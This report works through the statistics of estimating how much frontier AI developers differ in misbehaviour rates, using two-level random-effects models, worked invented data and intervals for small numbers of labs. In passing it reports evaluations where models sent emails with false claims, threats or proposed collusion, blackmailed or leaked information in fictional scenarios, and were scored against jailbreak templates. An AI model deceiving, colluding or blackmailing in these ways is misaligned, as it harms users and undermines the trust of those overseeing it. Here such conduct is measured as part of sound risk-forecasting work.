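# Estimating the variance between AI developers from five to eight frontier labs

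## What between-developer variance is and why a risk forecast needs it

In this report, between-developer variance measures how much AI developers differ in how often their models misbehave, for example by deceiving a user, sabotaging a task or acting outside their permissions. It matters most to people who forecast risk, because they usually have test results from several developers and want to draw conclusions about a developer or later model that hasn't been tested.

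Suppose evaluators have tested models from six developers for one such behaviour, and found it in anything from one test in 180 to one test in 17. A seventh developer is about to release a model, and a forecaster wants to predict its rate. If all six rates were near 2%, a prediction of about 2% would be reasonable. But because the rates differ as much as tenfold, the forecaster has to work out how much of the difference is due to chance in the testing and how much is a real difference between developers.

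A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats egregious misalignment in any developer's frontier model as evidence about how hard alignment is in general. It asks each developer to explain why it does not expect the same in its own models, reasoning that causes such as a badly specified reward are not specific to one company's training methods. That seems right, but the strength of the evidence depends on how much developers differ. A rival's test result is nearly as informative as a developer's own when the differences are slight, and provides less information as they grow, until it provides very little.

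### Rates, log-odds and a worked example

Statisticians seldom model such rates directly, because a rate cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and because an increase of half a percentage point doubles a rate of 0.5% but barely changes a rate of 30%. Instead, they work with the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p) for a rate p. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0 and a rate of 1% has log-odds of −4.6. For rare behaviours, adding 0.7 to the log-odds roughly doubles the rate. Similarly, medical statisticians routinely convert yes-or-no outcomes into logarithmic odds ratios before combining studies, as *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (Röver, 2017) describes.

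Every measured value also has a standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the measurement and the value that an endless run of the same tests would give. If x tests out of n show the behaviour, the standard error of the log-odds is approximately √(1/x + 1/(n−x)). When the behaviour is rare, 1/(n−x) is tiny, so the standard error depends almost entirely on x. It is about 0.4 when x is 6 and about 0.2 when x is 25.

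The following data set is invented, and none of its rows corresponds to a real company.

| Developer | Measured log-odds | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | −5.2 | 0.5% |
| B | −4.6 | 1.0% |
| C | −4.2 | 1.5% |
| D | −3.8 | 2.2% |
| E | −3.4 | 3.2% |
| F | −2.8 | 5.7% |

The mean is −4.0, which corresponds to a rate of 1.8%, and the sample standard deviation is 0.86. Each measurement has a standard error of 0.4, which corresponds to a little over six bad cases per developer. To find that many, the evaluators would have needed roughly 1,150 tests at Developer A but fewer than 120 at Developer F. In real data, the standard error would differ from row to row.

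### The two-level model

The usual model for data of this form has one line for the measurements and one for the developers:

y_j ~ N(θ_j, s_j²)

θ_j ~ N(μ, τ²)

Here y_j is the log-odds that evaluators measured for developer j, s_j is its standard error, and θ_j is the developer's true log-odds, which nobody observes. N(a, b) is a normal distribution with mean a and variance b. The true log-odds vary around an average μ with standard deviation τ. We call τ the between-developer standard deviation and τ² the between-developer variance.

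The difference θ_j − μ is developer j's random effect. It is called "random" because the analyst treats each developer's departure from the average as a draw from one common distribution, not because companies behave by chance. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) sets out the same model for medical studies and treats the units as exchangeable. For developers, that would mean an analyst had no reason, before seeing the results, to expect a higher rate from one than from another, which is a strong assumption for companies as different as these.

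They also point out that the model treats the standard errors as known, which is usually only an approximation, and that the normal distribution may fit poorly when studies are small. Six bad cases per developer is a small number, so an analyst with the raw counts would do better to replace the first line with a binomial distribution. The second line, which contains τ, would not change.

Together, the two lines imply that y_j varies around μ with variance τ² + s_j². Measurement error therefore inflates the spread of 0.86 in the table, making it too large an estimate of τ. Squaring 0.86 gives 0.74. Subtracting the 0.16 due to measurement error leaves 0.58, whose square root is about 0.76. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only six developers, but it is usable as a working value.

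A Bayesian analysis treats μ and τ as uncertain. It starts with a prior distribution, which describes the values the analyst finds plausible before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data produces a posterior distribution, which describes the values that remain plausible afterwards. The prior for τ usually has little influence when there are many groups, but Röver and colleagues warn that its exact form may become crucial when there are few.

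### How much each developer's own data count

An analyst could estimate the six true rates by combining all the data (complete pooling) or by using only each developer's own data (no pooling). *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) gives these standard names and describes hierarchical models as a compromise between the two. The value of τ determines where the compromise falls. If τ is 0, every θ_j equals μ, so all six developers share a true log-odds of −4.0 and the differences in the table are noise, which is complete pooling. If τ is very large, the true values are almost unrelated and the best estimate for each developer is its own measurement, which is no pooling.

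For any τ in between, the model moves each developer's estimate part of the way toward the average. This is partial pooling. Given μ and τ, the estimate is

μ + w_j (y_j − μ), with w_j = τ²/(τ² + s_j²).

The weight w_j is the share given to the developer's own data. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) derives this formula for a similar problem, where the groups are subgroups of a test population, and shows that the remaining variance of θ_j is w_j s_j². Noisy data get a low weight, and so do precise data if τ is even smaller than s_j.

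The table below applies the formula to Developer F, the worst of the six, with μ fixed at −4.0. The last column gives the range that would contain 95% of untested developers under the same assumptions.

| τ | Weight on own data | Estimated rate, Developer F | 95% range, untested developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 2.3% | 1.2% to 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 3.2% | 0.8% to 3.9% |
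| 0.76 | 0.78 | 4.5% | 0.4% to 7.5% |
| 1.5 | 0.93 | 5.3% | 0.1% to 26% |

This pull toward the average is justified because it reduces expected error. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) contains a short proof that the weighted estimate has a mean squared error of w·s², against s² for the raw measurement. In the example, with τ at 0.76, the error falls from 0.16 to about 0.125. But the proof assumes that μ and τ are known, and the gain is an average over all the developers that the common distribution could produce. For a developer far from the average, the weighted estimate can be worse than the raw measurement. If Developer F's true rate is 5.7%, partial pooling will typically put it at about 4.5%, so the method tends to make the worst developers look better than they are.

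### The developer nobody has tested

An untested developer has no y_j to weigh against the average, so a risk forecast for it must rely on the second line of the model, N(μ, τ²), which requires a value for τ. In the last column of the table, the middle of the range is 1.8% in every row because μ stays the same, but the upper end rises from 2.6% to 26% as τ goes from 0.2 to 1.5. Someone deciding whether a new developer's model could plausibly misbehave in more than one case in ten would answer no with τ at 0.2 and yes with τ at 1.5, even though the six measurements and the average are the same.

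The expected rate also shifts, though less. A developer one unit of log-odds above the mean has a rate of 4.7%, and one a unit below has a rate of 0.7%. Their average is 2.7%, compared with 1.8% for a developer at the mean. So even a forecaster who wants only a single number needs a value for τ.

### How many frontier developers there are

The number of developers in the data, J, is small because the industry is small, though the exact count varies by source. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which has outside experts grade companies' safety practices, covered nine in its July 2026 edition: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The institute, a nonprofit, chose them using a public leaderboard of models, signs of continued investment, and a rule that North America, Europe and Asia must each have at least one entry.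 Mistral is the only European company. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time of selection, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained research. A stricter definition of "frontier" could exclude one or both, leaving eight or seven developers.

Other lists differ in which companies they include as well as how many. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, in a copy from June 2025, lists six members of this industry safety body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only four of them are also in the index, and the two lists together name eleven companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from a research group that estimates how much computing power AI companies use, covers "five of the world's top frontier AI developers".

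State laws define frontier developers by size. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says that law defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Large frontier developers operating in New York must register by January 1, 2027, so an official count may soon exist. California's SB 53 uses the same two thresholds, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says it covers "only a handful" of companies. *SB 53 FAQs*, an earlier explainer that appears to date from 2025, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed the computing threshold. That count is now out of date, but it shows that counting developers by public disclosures can give a much lower number than counting them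 from a leaderboard.

A data set rarely covers every developer on the roster, either. Five of the nine companies in the index answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, so a study that relied on similar cooperation from developers would have had J = 5. Five to eight developers is a reasonable number to expect in a comparison of frontier labs. The choice of roster also affects τ, because a list of only the best-resourced American companies may well show less spread than one that includes companies from every continent. A forecaster therefore has to say which population the untested developer belongs to.

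Medical researchers have long worked with similarly small numbers of studies. According to figures Röver cites, half of the meta-analyses in the Cochrane Library, a large collection of medical evidence reviews, combine three or fewer studies, and three quarters combine six or fewer. But medical researchers can run another trial, whereas nobody can create another frontier developer just to improve an estimate.

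### Why more models or more tests do not help

Models are much easier to find than developers, so counting models can make a sample of developers look larger than it is. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) had 13 models run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation and classified 2,583 emails between them. They labelled 12.6% of the emails misaligned, meaning that the email made a false factual claim, manipulated, threatened or proposed collusion. The 13 models came from four developers. The average rates were 15.2% for Anthropic's five models, 11.9% for Google's four and 11.2% for OpenAI's three, while xAI had only one model.

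The standard deviation between those three averages was 2.2 percentage points, while models from the same developer differed by 10.0 points on average. Li and colleagues conclude that the provider is not the main factor in misalignment rates. That holds for the emails they studied, but it is weak evidence about τ. Given the scatter among each developer's own models, chance alone would make three such averages differ by about 5.5 points, so the data are compatible with no real difference between developers and also with a fairly large one that happened not to show. Having 13 models makes each developer's average more reliable, but there are still only three data points for estimating the spread between developers.

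The developer mattered far more in *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming inside a game engine that also covered 13 models, from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and GLM families. Its analysis nests the models within families because versions in a family share training data, tooling and post-training, and treating them as unrelated would understate how alike their answers are. Randomly shuffling the family labels reduced the share of the variance in ability that lay between families to about 0.25, significantly below the share under the true labels. The two results do not conflict, because this benchmark measures skill and the vending simulation measures conduct. They do suggest that τ is specific to the behaviour and the test, so a value from one evaluation may not carry over to another.

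Adding test questions shrinks s_j, which mainly improves the estimates for developers already in the data. At τ = 0.76, cutting the standard error from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the weight on a developer's own results from 0.78 to 0.94. The estimate of the average μ improves much less. Its standard error is √((τ² + s²)/J), which is 0.35 for the six invented developers. Four times as many tests at every developer would lower it to 0.32, and an unlimited number would lower it only to 0.31, whereas adding six more developers, tested equally thoroughly, would lower it to 0.25. The number of developers also limits the estimate of τ, because even with perfect measurements the analyst would have only six true values from which to judge how widely developers vary.

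## Spread among today's developers and spread in a wider population

The phrase "how much developers differ" can refer to two quantities, and extra testing settles only one of them.

The finite-population standard deviation is the spread among the developers actually in the data. For J developers with true log-odds θ_j and average θ̄, it is

S = √( Σ(θ_j − θ̄)² / (J − 1) ).

The superpopulation standard deviation, τ, is the spread of the wider distribution N(μ, τ²) in the two-level model. S describes six particular companies, whereas τ also covers companies outside the data, including those not yet founded. *MMANOVA* (2012), a paper on analysing variation in grouped data, draws the same distinction between the levels of a factor that have occurred and all those that could occur.

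According to Gelman's *Analysis of variance* (2005), the superpopulation value gives the uncertainty in predicting a new member of the group, and the finite-population value describes the existing members. Dividing by J − 1 makes S² equal to τ² on average, so the 0.76 calculated earlier can serve as a point estimate of both S and τ, but it is a much better estimate of S.

Gelman illustrates this with an extreme case with only two groups and a large amount of data on each. The analyst knows both true values almost exactly, and so knows S. But the only evidence about τ is the difference between those two values, and a 95% interval for τ runs from 0.45S to about 32S.

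The same thing happens less dramatically with six developers. Suppose S and τ are both 0.76 and every developer's measurement has standard error s. If evaluators repeated the tests on the same six developers, their estimate of S² would vary from one repetition to the next with variance (2s⁴ + 4s²S²)/(J − 1). An estimate of τ² also depends on which six developers happened to exist, which raises its variance to 2(τ² + s²)²/(J − 1). Converting both to the scale of standard deviations gives these approximate errors:

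| Standard error of each measurement | Tests needed, relative to now | Error in estimating S | Error in estimating τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1× | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 4× | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 16× | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 0 | unlimited | 0 | 0.24 |

Sixteen times as many tests would cut the error in S by more than three quarters and the error in τ by about a fifth. Testing beyond that would barely improve the estimate of τ. The symmetric margin of error of 0.24 understates how far above 0.76 the true τ could be.

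An analyst may need both quantities from the same data set, depending on the question. One of Gelman's examples uses connection times for internet messages between many pairs of sites, recorded for two service companies over 25 hours in each of two weeks. He considers the finite-population value sensible for comparing the two companies or the 25 hours. The sites and weeks were samples from a larger set, so conclusions about other sites or weeks would need the superpopulation value.

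### Four model families in OpenGameEval

A published figure for the spread between AI providers can look very precise but describe only the providers tested. For example, *OpenGameEval*, Roblox's game-programming benchmark, tested 13 models on 84 core tasks between May and July 2026, with 16 attempts per model at each task, or 17,472 attempts in total. The pass rates below are the share of attempts that succeeded, and the family means are simple averages of the published rates.

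| Family | Models | Lowest and highest pass rate | Family mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 50.6% to 51.6% | 51.2% |
| Claude | 3 | 45.5% to 51.7% | 49.6% |
| GPT | 5 | 40.0% to 47.3% | 42.8% |
| GLM | 2 | 36.7% to 42.9% | 39.8% |

The researchers then fitted an item-response model, which estimates the ability of each AI model together with the difficulty of each task and how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. They wrote ability as

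ability = √ρ × (family effect) + √(1 − ρ) × (effect of the individual model),

where both effects have a standard normal distribution. Total variance is 1 whatever the value of ρ, which is the share of variance between families in the superpopulation. Its prior was uniform between 0 and 1.

The headline share is a finite-population share, which is a different quantity from ρ. For each posterior draw, the researchers averaged the 13 models' fitted abilities within each family and divided the variance of those family means by the total variance. The result was 0.792, with a 95% interval from 0.707 to 0.871. The interval is narrow because the share depends only on the abilities of these 13 models, which 1,344 attempts per model determine fairly well.

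They also checked whether the result depended on their modelling choices. Much more diffuse priors on the task parameters raised the estimated spread of task difficulty from 1.50 to 8.04 but left the share at 0.793. Removing the family level from the statistical model gave a share of 0.762. Shuffling the family labels gave 0.247, which is about what chance would produce, since four random groups among 13 models account on average for (4 − 1)/(13 − 1), or 0.25, of the variance.

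These checks make it hard to doubt that the four families differ in this skill. However, the diffuse priors applied to the tasks, not the families, and refitting the model cannot add families to the sample. Even if the four family values were measured without error, the 95% interval for the population standard deviation would run from 0.57 to 3.73 times the sample value.

The four family means in the table have a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points, so by this calculation the population value could be anywhere from about 3 to 20 points. A forecaster would expect a fifth family to average between 40% and 52% using the lower figure, and between 6% and 85% using the higher one. These ranges assume that the family means are exact and the population is normally distributed, and both assumptions are generous for averages of two to five models.

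*OpenGameEval* includes one calculation that does generalise across families, and its interval is far wider. The researchers checked whether newer models had gained an unfair advantage on tasks that had been public for longer. They calculated the change for each family (+0.7 points for Claude, +2.9 for GPT, −1.6 for GLM and −5.8 for Gemini) and treated the four families as independent units. The mean was −1.0, with a 95% interval from −6.9 to +5.0. The interval is based on only those four values, although thousands of attempts went into calculating them.

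### Between-organisation shares in a safety audit

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent to *OpenGameEval* for conduct. It checks whether different safety benchmarks for AI agents rank models in the same order. Its original panel had up to 22 models from nine organisations, including six from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, Google and Cohere.

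In July 2026 they expanded the panel to 41 models from 12 organisations, using two tests that do not require tool use. The misalignment test gives a model 100 decisions in fictional scenarios and measures how often it avoids blackmail or leaking information. The jailbreak test puts 50 forbidden requests inside each of three templates designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and scores how safely the model responds.

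The differences were large even between models with similar scores on general-knowledge tests. In one such group, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of decisions, xAI's Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Wang and colleagues took the seven organisations with at least three models each, 33 models in all, and adjusted the safety rankings for knowledge scores. After this adjustment, differences between organisations accounted for 0.508 of the variation in misalignment and 0.674 of the variation in jailbreak safety. By the same reasoning as before, meaningless organisation labels would account for about 6/32, or 0.19, of the variation.

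They also report an effect size, ε², that corrects for this chance component. It was 0.34 for misalignment and 0.57 for jailbreak safety. Leaving out one organisation at a time gave values from 0.27 to 0.39 for misalignment and from 0.41 to 0.69 for jailbreak safety.

Those ranges are not confidence intervals for organisations in general. Every recalculation uses six of the same seven organisations, so the results vary less than results from seven new organisations would. To correct for this, the jackknife, a standard method for turning leave-one-out results into a standard error, multiplies their standard deviation by √(J − 1), which is about 2.4 here. Even with this correction, seven organisations is a small sample for the method.

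Wang and colleagues avoid this mistake by calling the figures "fixed-roster descriptions, not population tests". They decline to calculate a p-value by shuffling the organisation labels because they do not regard the labels as interchangeable across models. They also note that their knowledge tests may miss other kinds of ability, and the link between knowledge and safety is positive at some organisations and negative at others. Their caution seems right. The shares are decent evidence that the organisation mattered among these 33 models, but weak evidence about how much an eighth organisation would differ.

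The audit also shows that a correlation can accurately describe a small roster but poorly predict what happens when more models are added. With the first seven models, two of the benchmarks appeared to be negatively related, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02, and about a quarter of random seven-model subsets of those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

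A much larger roster may represent a different population, so it does not necessarily solve the problem. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found that the contributor accounted for about 9% of the variance relevant to rankings. That is far below the shares above, but many of the entries were modified copies of a few base models, and "contributor" was a grouping built from submission records. A forecaster interested in frontier labs should not treat 9% as a better estimate of the same quantity.

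### Are the existing labs the whole population?

Someone could object that the superpopulation doesn't exist, because there are only a handful of frontier labs and an evaluator can test nearly all of them. On this view, the only spread to estimate is S, the spread among those labs.

Statisticians have argued about this in other fields. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (2017) points out that when a data set covers all 50 American states, a standard error based on random sampling should be zero. Researchers who still report an ordinary standard error implicitly assume that the states were drawn at random from a superpopulation. *Caveats for using statistical significance tests in research assessments* (2011), following the statisticians Berk and Freedman, criticizes this idea as circular, because the superpopulation is defined as whatever population the data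 would have come from if they had been a random sample.

The objection is correct for comparisons between current labs. A company deciding whether to buy from Developer A or Developer F needs the difference between their rates, which is measured at 2.4 units of log-odds with a standard error of about 0.57. Considering hypothetical developers would not make that difference more relevant. Zaslavsky (2005), in *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"*, adds that even S is rarely of interest in such cases, because people choosing among specific units usually want rankings and differences. The analyst may still use τ to decide how far to move each estimate toward the average, but only as a step in the calculation.

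Accepting the objection would not change the fitted model either. Gelman imagines a study of five medical treatments that everyone believes are the only ones, until someone discovers that they belong to a larger family. The estimates for the five treatments stay the same, and so do the estimates of S and τ. But τ now has a use, because it describes the treatments that nobody has studied yet.

Frontier AI is more like the second situation, because the set of developers changes. When a new company enters, its rate is not among the six that S summarises, and a forecast for it must assume that it is somehow related to the developers already tested. Zaslavsky says that researchers looking for a general law tend to treat even the 50 states as part of a larger hypothetical population. In *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"* (2005), Gelman agrees that the superpopulation summary is the relevant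 one for predicting new groups, but concedes that it is inherently difficult to estimate with only five groups.

The charge of circularity is partly right. Six data points cannot show that a seventh developer comes from the same distribution, and a new entrant that copies another lab's methods, or has no safety staff, may well come from a different one. Forecasters who assume a superpopulation are therefore judging that the new developer is similar to the tested ones, and they should defend that judgement. But unlike the significance tests that the critics had in mind, a forecast can eventually be checked, because evaluators can test the new developer and see whether its rate fell inside the predicted range. A forecaster who refused to assume any population would have no basis for using the existing results.

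A reorganised lab poses much the same problem. If two labs merge, or a lab replaces its training methods and most of the people responsible for safety, the old test results may no longer apply, even if the name stays the same. In an extreme case, it would be safer to treat the lab as a new entrant.

### A lab's own next model

The hardest case is the next model from a lab that evaluators have already tested. The earlier tests suggest using the lab's own record, but that record does not include the new model. *Sampling Issues in Bibliometric Analysis* (2014) describes a similar difficulty for a research institution with complete records of its own publications. One reason for treating those records as a sample is that they cover only one or a few points in time and leave out future publications.

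How well the lab's record predicts its next model's rate depends on r, the correlation between the lab's departures from the industry average in one generation and the next. At r = 1 the next model has the same true rate as the current one, and at r = 0 its rate is as hard to predict as a new entrant's. The table shows the effect of r for Developer A, which had the lowest measured rate at 0.5%. It assumes that τ is 0.76 and that the industry average stays at 1.8%.

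| r | Middle estimate for Developer A's next model | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.4% to 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.3% to 4.2% |
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.4% to 7.5% |

If r is close to 1, Developer A could reasonably claim that its next model will misbehave in fewer than 2% of cases. At r = 0.5, the same test results do not safely support that claim. The superpopulation therefore matters for existing labs too, unless their behaviour carries over almost perfectly from one model to the next.

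The data in *OpenGameEval* show why r is hard to guess. Between an older and a newer model, Claude, GPT and GLM each gained about 6 points in pass rate, while Gemini stayed flat. Because three of the four families moved by almost the same amount, much of the change may have been progress across the industry, which would leave the families' relative positions largely intact. But the gain is also slightly larger than the standard deviation between the family means, which might mean that a family's past results are a poor guide to its next model's. An evaluator with only one generation per developer cannot separate these explanations or estimate r.

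## How little five to eight developers reveal about the variance

The margins of error for τ given earlier were approximate and symmetric. If every developer has the same standard error s, an analyst can calculate an exact interval instead.

### From six measurements to an interval

Under the two-level model, each measured log-odds y_j is a draw from N(μ, τ² + s²). Let S_y be the sample standard deviation of the J measurements, which is 0.86 in the invented data. Unlike S, it includes measurement error. The quantity

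(J − 1)S_y² / (τ² + s²)

then follows a chi-square distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of J − 1 squared, independent draws from N(0, 1). The number is J − 1 instead of J because nobody knows μ, so the analyst has to measure deviations from the sample mean. Those deviations always add up to zero, which means that any five of the six determine the last one.

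With five degrees of freedom, a chi-square variable falls below 0.831 in 2.5% of cases and above 12.83 in another 2.5%. In the other 95% of cases, for six developers,

0.831 < 5S_y² / (τ² + s²) < 12.83.

Rearranging this gives a 95% confidence interval for τ²:

5S_y²/12.83 − s² < τ² < 5S_y²/0.831 − s².

If someone repeated the exercise with new sets of six developers, intervals calculated this way would include the true value 95% of the time. The table shows the interval that would remain if measurement error were zero, with limits given as multiples of the observed standard deviation.

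| Developers | Lower limit | Upper limit | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.87 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 2.45 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 2.20 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 2.04 | 3.1 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

With five to eight developers, the true τ could plausibly be two or three times the observed spread, but is unlikely to be much less than 0.6 times it. This range is lopsided because a few draws from a wide distribution often land close together, whereas draws from a narrow one rarely land far apart. Estimating τ to within about a quarter of its value would require around 50 frontier developers.

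In the invented data, the squared deviations from the mean add up to 3.68. The lower limit for τ² is 3.68/12.83 − 0.16 = 0.13, and the upper limit is 3.68/0.831 − 0.16 = 4.27. Taking square roots gives an interval for τ from 0.36 to 2.07, with a point estimate of 0.76.

That range is too wide to settle most practical questions. The six measurements are compatible with both a τ of 0.36 and a τ of 2.07. If the average developer's rate is 1.8%, the lower value implies that 95% of untested developers have rates between 0.9% and 3.6%, while the higher value implies a range from 0.03% to 51%.

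The calculation also assumes that developers' true log-odds follow a normal distribution, which nobody can check with six values. If the real distribution had heavier tails, with an occasional developer far from the rest, S_y² would vary more from one set of developers to another. With six developers and no measurement error, the variance of S_y² would be more than twice as large under a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, than under a normal distribution. The interval from 0.36 to 2.07 is therefore probably too narrow.

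### More tests or more developers

More tests reduce s, but the degrees of freedom stay at J − 1. The following intervals hold the point estimate at 0.76 for any amount of testing and any number of developers.

| Developers | Standard error of each measurement | 95% interval for τ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.36 to 2.07 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.45 to 1.91 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.47 to 1.86 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 0.46 to 1.40 |
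| 30 | 0.4 | 0.55 to 1.08 |

Unlimited testing of six developers would lower the upper limit from 2.07 to 1.86. Doubling the number of developers, with no extra tests at each, would lower it to 1.40.

Chang, Huang and Ing (2021), in *Inference of Random Effects for Linear Mixed-Effects Models*, prove a general version of this result. They study data in clusters, such as pupils in schools, and let the amount of data in each cluster grow without limit while the number of clusters, m, stays fixed. The maximum likelihood estimate of the between-cluster variance then converges to the average squared random effect across those m clusters, which generally differs from the population variance. They derive a chi-square interval that remains valid for fixed m and note that its length does not shrink to zero as the clusters grow.

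The formula has m degrees of freedom because its conditions keep the fixed part of the model almost uncorrelated with the random effects. Here the analyst estimates both the average and the spread from the same six values, so the correct number of degrees of freedom is J − 1.

Chang and colleagues also criticise the common interval that treats the estimated variance as normally distributed and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. With six clusters, its lower limit is negative, which is impossible for a variance. On the standard deviation scale, its upper limit is 1.46 times the estimate, compared with 2.20 times for the chi-square interval. The normal interval therefore makes large values of τ seem less plausible than they are, and those values matter most in a risk forecast.

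Partial pooling can still be useful when τ is poorly estimated. In a simplified case where the average is known and each cluster has plenty of data, Chang and colleagues show that pulling estimates toward the average reduces expected error, provided there are more than four clusters. The expected gain with eight clusters is about three times the gain with five. So an analyst with six developers can reasonably use partial pooling to estimate their six rates, even though the same value of τ is a weak basis for predicting the rate of a seventh.

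### When the standard errors differ

Real evaluations rarely give every developer the same standard error, so a single s is usually unavailable. The Q-profile interval handles this by giving each developer its own variance. For any candidate value of τ², the analyst calculates

Q(τ²) = Σ (y_j − μ̂)² / (τ² + s_j²),

where μ̂ is the average of the measurements weighted by 1/(τ² + s_j²). If the model holds and the standard errors are known, Q(τ²) at the true τ² again has a chi-square distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. Q falls as the candidate τ² rises, so the analyst tries different values until Q equals 12.83, which gives the lower limit for six developers, and then 0.831, which gives the upper one. With equal standard errors, Q reduces to the expression in the first derivation.

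Suppose evaluators had run 500 tests at each of the six invented developers and measured the same log-odds. Developer A would have about three bad cases and a standard error of 0.61, while Developer F would have about 29 and a standard error of 0.19. The Q-profile interval for τ would run from 0.37 to 2.06, almost exactly as before. The unequal precision barely changes the interval because most of the uncertainty comes from having only six developers.

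*Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis* (Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues, 2015) reviews seven ways of calculating an interval for the between-study variance in medical research. It recommends the Q-profile method and a close relative that weights the studies differently. Changing the weights can move the limits a good deal but does not make the interval narrow. In a worked example from *Methods for calculating confidence and credible intervals for the residual between-study variance*, three versions gave upper limits of 0.69, 1.13 and 1.49, all with lower limits close to zero.

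Another common choice is the profile-likelihood interval, which contains every value of τ² that a likelihood-ratio test does not reject (*Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analyses*, 2019). For the invented data with equal standard errors, the restricted-likelihood version runs from 0.32 to 1.83. The upper limit is lower than 2.07 because the usual cut-off for the test is accurate only for large numbers of developers. According to *Confidence intervals for the between-study variance in random-effects meta-analysis*, intervals based on large-sample arguments generally fail to achieve their stated coverage.

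A forecaster who cares only about how large τ could be can put all of the 5% error at the upper end of a Q-profile interval instead of splitting it evenly between the two ends. For the invented data, this gives a 95% upper limit of 1.75. The stated 95% is correct only if the forecaster chooses the split before seeing the results.

The method would be exact if the standard errors were known, but they are estimates. van Aert, van Assen and Viechtbauer (2019), in *Statistical properties of methods based on the Q‐statistic*, tested how much this matters by simulating comparisons between two groups with rare outcomes. With 30 people per group, the intervals kept at least 90% coverage for five or ten studies if the outcome occurred in 5% or more of the control group. Coverage was much worse with 160 studies. For a handful of developers, this error in coverage is probably a smaller problem than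 the width of the interval, but the binomial model is a better choice when a developer has only two or three bad cases.

### Why maximum likelihood comes out too low

The choice of point estimate matters too, because many analysts put a single value of τ into their forecasts and ignore the interval. For the invented data, maximum likelihood gives 0.67 and REML gives 0.76. Maximum likelihood picks the values of μ and τ that make the observed data most probable. With equal standard errors, it divides the sum of squared deviations by J before subtracting the measurement error:

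3.68/6 − 0.16 = 0.45, whose square root is 0.67.

This is too low on average because the sample mean sits closer to the data than the true mean does. The sum of squares around the true mean is

Σ(y_j − μ)² = Σ(y_j − ȳ)² + J(ȳ − μ)²,

where ȳ is the sample mean. The last term has an average value of τ² + s², but an analyst who does not know μ never sees it. Dividing the rest by J loses a share 1/J of the total variance, which is 20% with five developers, 17% with six and 12.5% with eight. With 30 it is only 3%, so people who work with large data sets can ignore it.

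REML corrects for the missing term by subtracting ½ ln Σ 1/(τ² + s_j²) from the ordinary log-likelihood (Veroniki et al.). When all the standard errors are equal, this changes the divisor from J to J − 1, which gives the 0.76 calculated earlier.

Correcting the average does not make an individual estimate reliable. The chi-square distribution is skewed, so most data sets give an estimate of the variance somewhat below the true value, and a few give one far above it. With six developers, the REML estimate is below the true τ in 58% of data sets, and the maximum likelihood estimate is below it in 69%. Veroniki and colleagues note that maximum likelihood often has a smaller mean squared error than other estimators, but that two of the studies they reviewed recommended avoiding it because of its downward bias. That advice seems right for risk forecasts, because underestimating τ makes an untested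 developer look more predictable than it is.

### Estimates of exactly zero

Both methods subtract the measurement error from the observed spread. The result is negative if the measurements happen to lie closer together than expected from their standard errors alone. A variance cannot be negative, so the software reports zero. Statisticians call this a boundary estimate because zero is at the edge of the permitted range.

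With REML and equal standard errors, this happens whenever S_y is no larger than s, and the chi-square distribution gives the probability. For six developers:

| True τ | REML estimate is zero | Maximum likelihood estimate is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 69% |
| half the standard error | 45% | 56% |
| equal to the standard error | 22% | 30% |
| twice the standard error | 4% | 6% |

When the true τ equals the standard error, REML estimates it as zero 26% of the time with five developers and 16% of the time with eight. Zero estimates are therefore common with so few developers, even when the developers differ.

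A zero estimate is very weak evidence that developers are alike. Suppose an analyst initially considers τ equally likely to be 0 or half the standard error. REML returns zero almost as often in the second case as in the first, so a zero raises the probability that τ is 0 only from 50% to 56%. A zero is better evidence against large differences, because REML seldom returns one when τ is twice the standard error. But how large a τ that is depends on how thoroughly the evaluators tested, since it would be 0.8 with a standard error of 0.4 and 2 with a standard error of 1.

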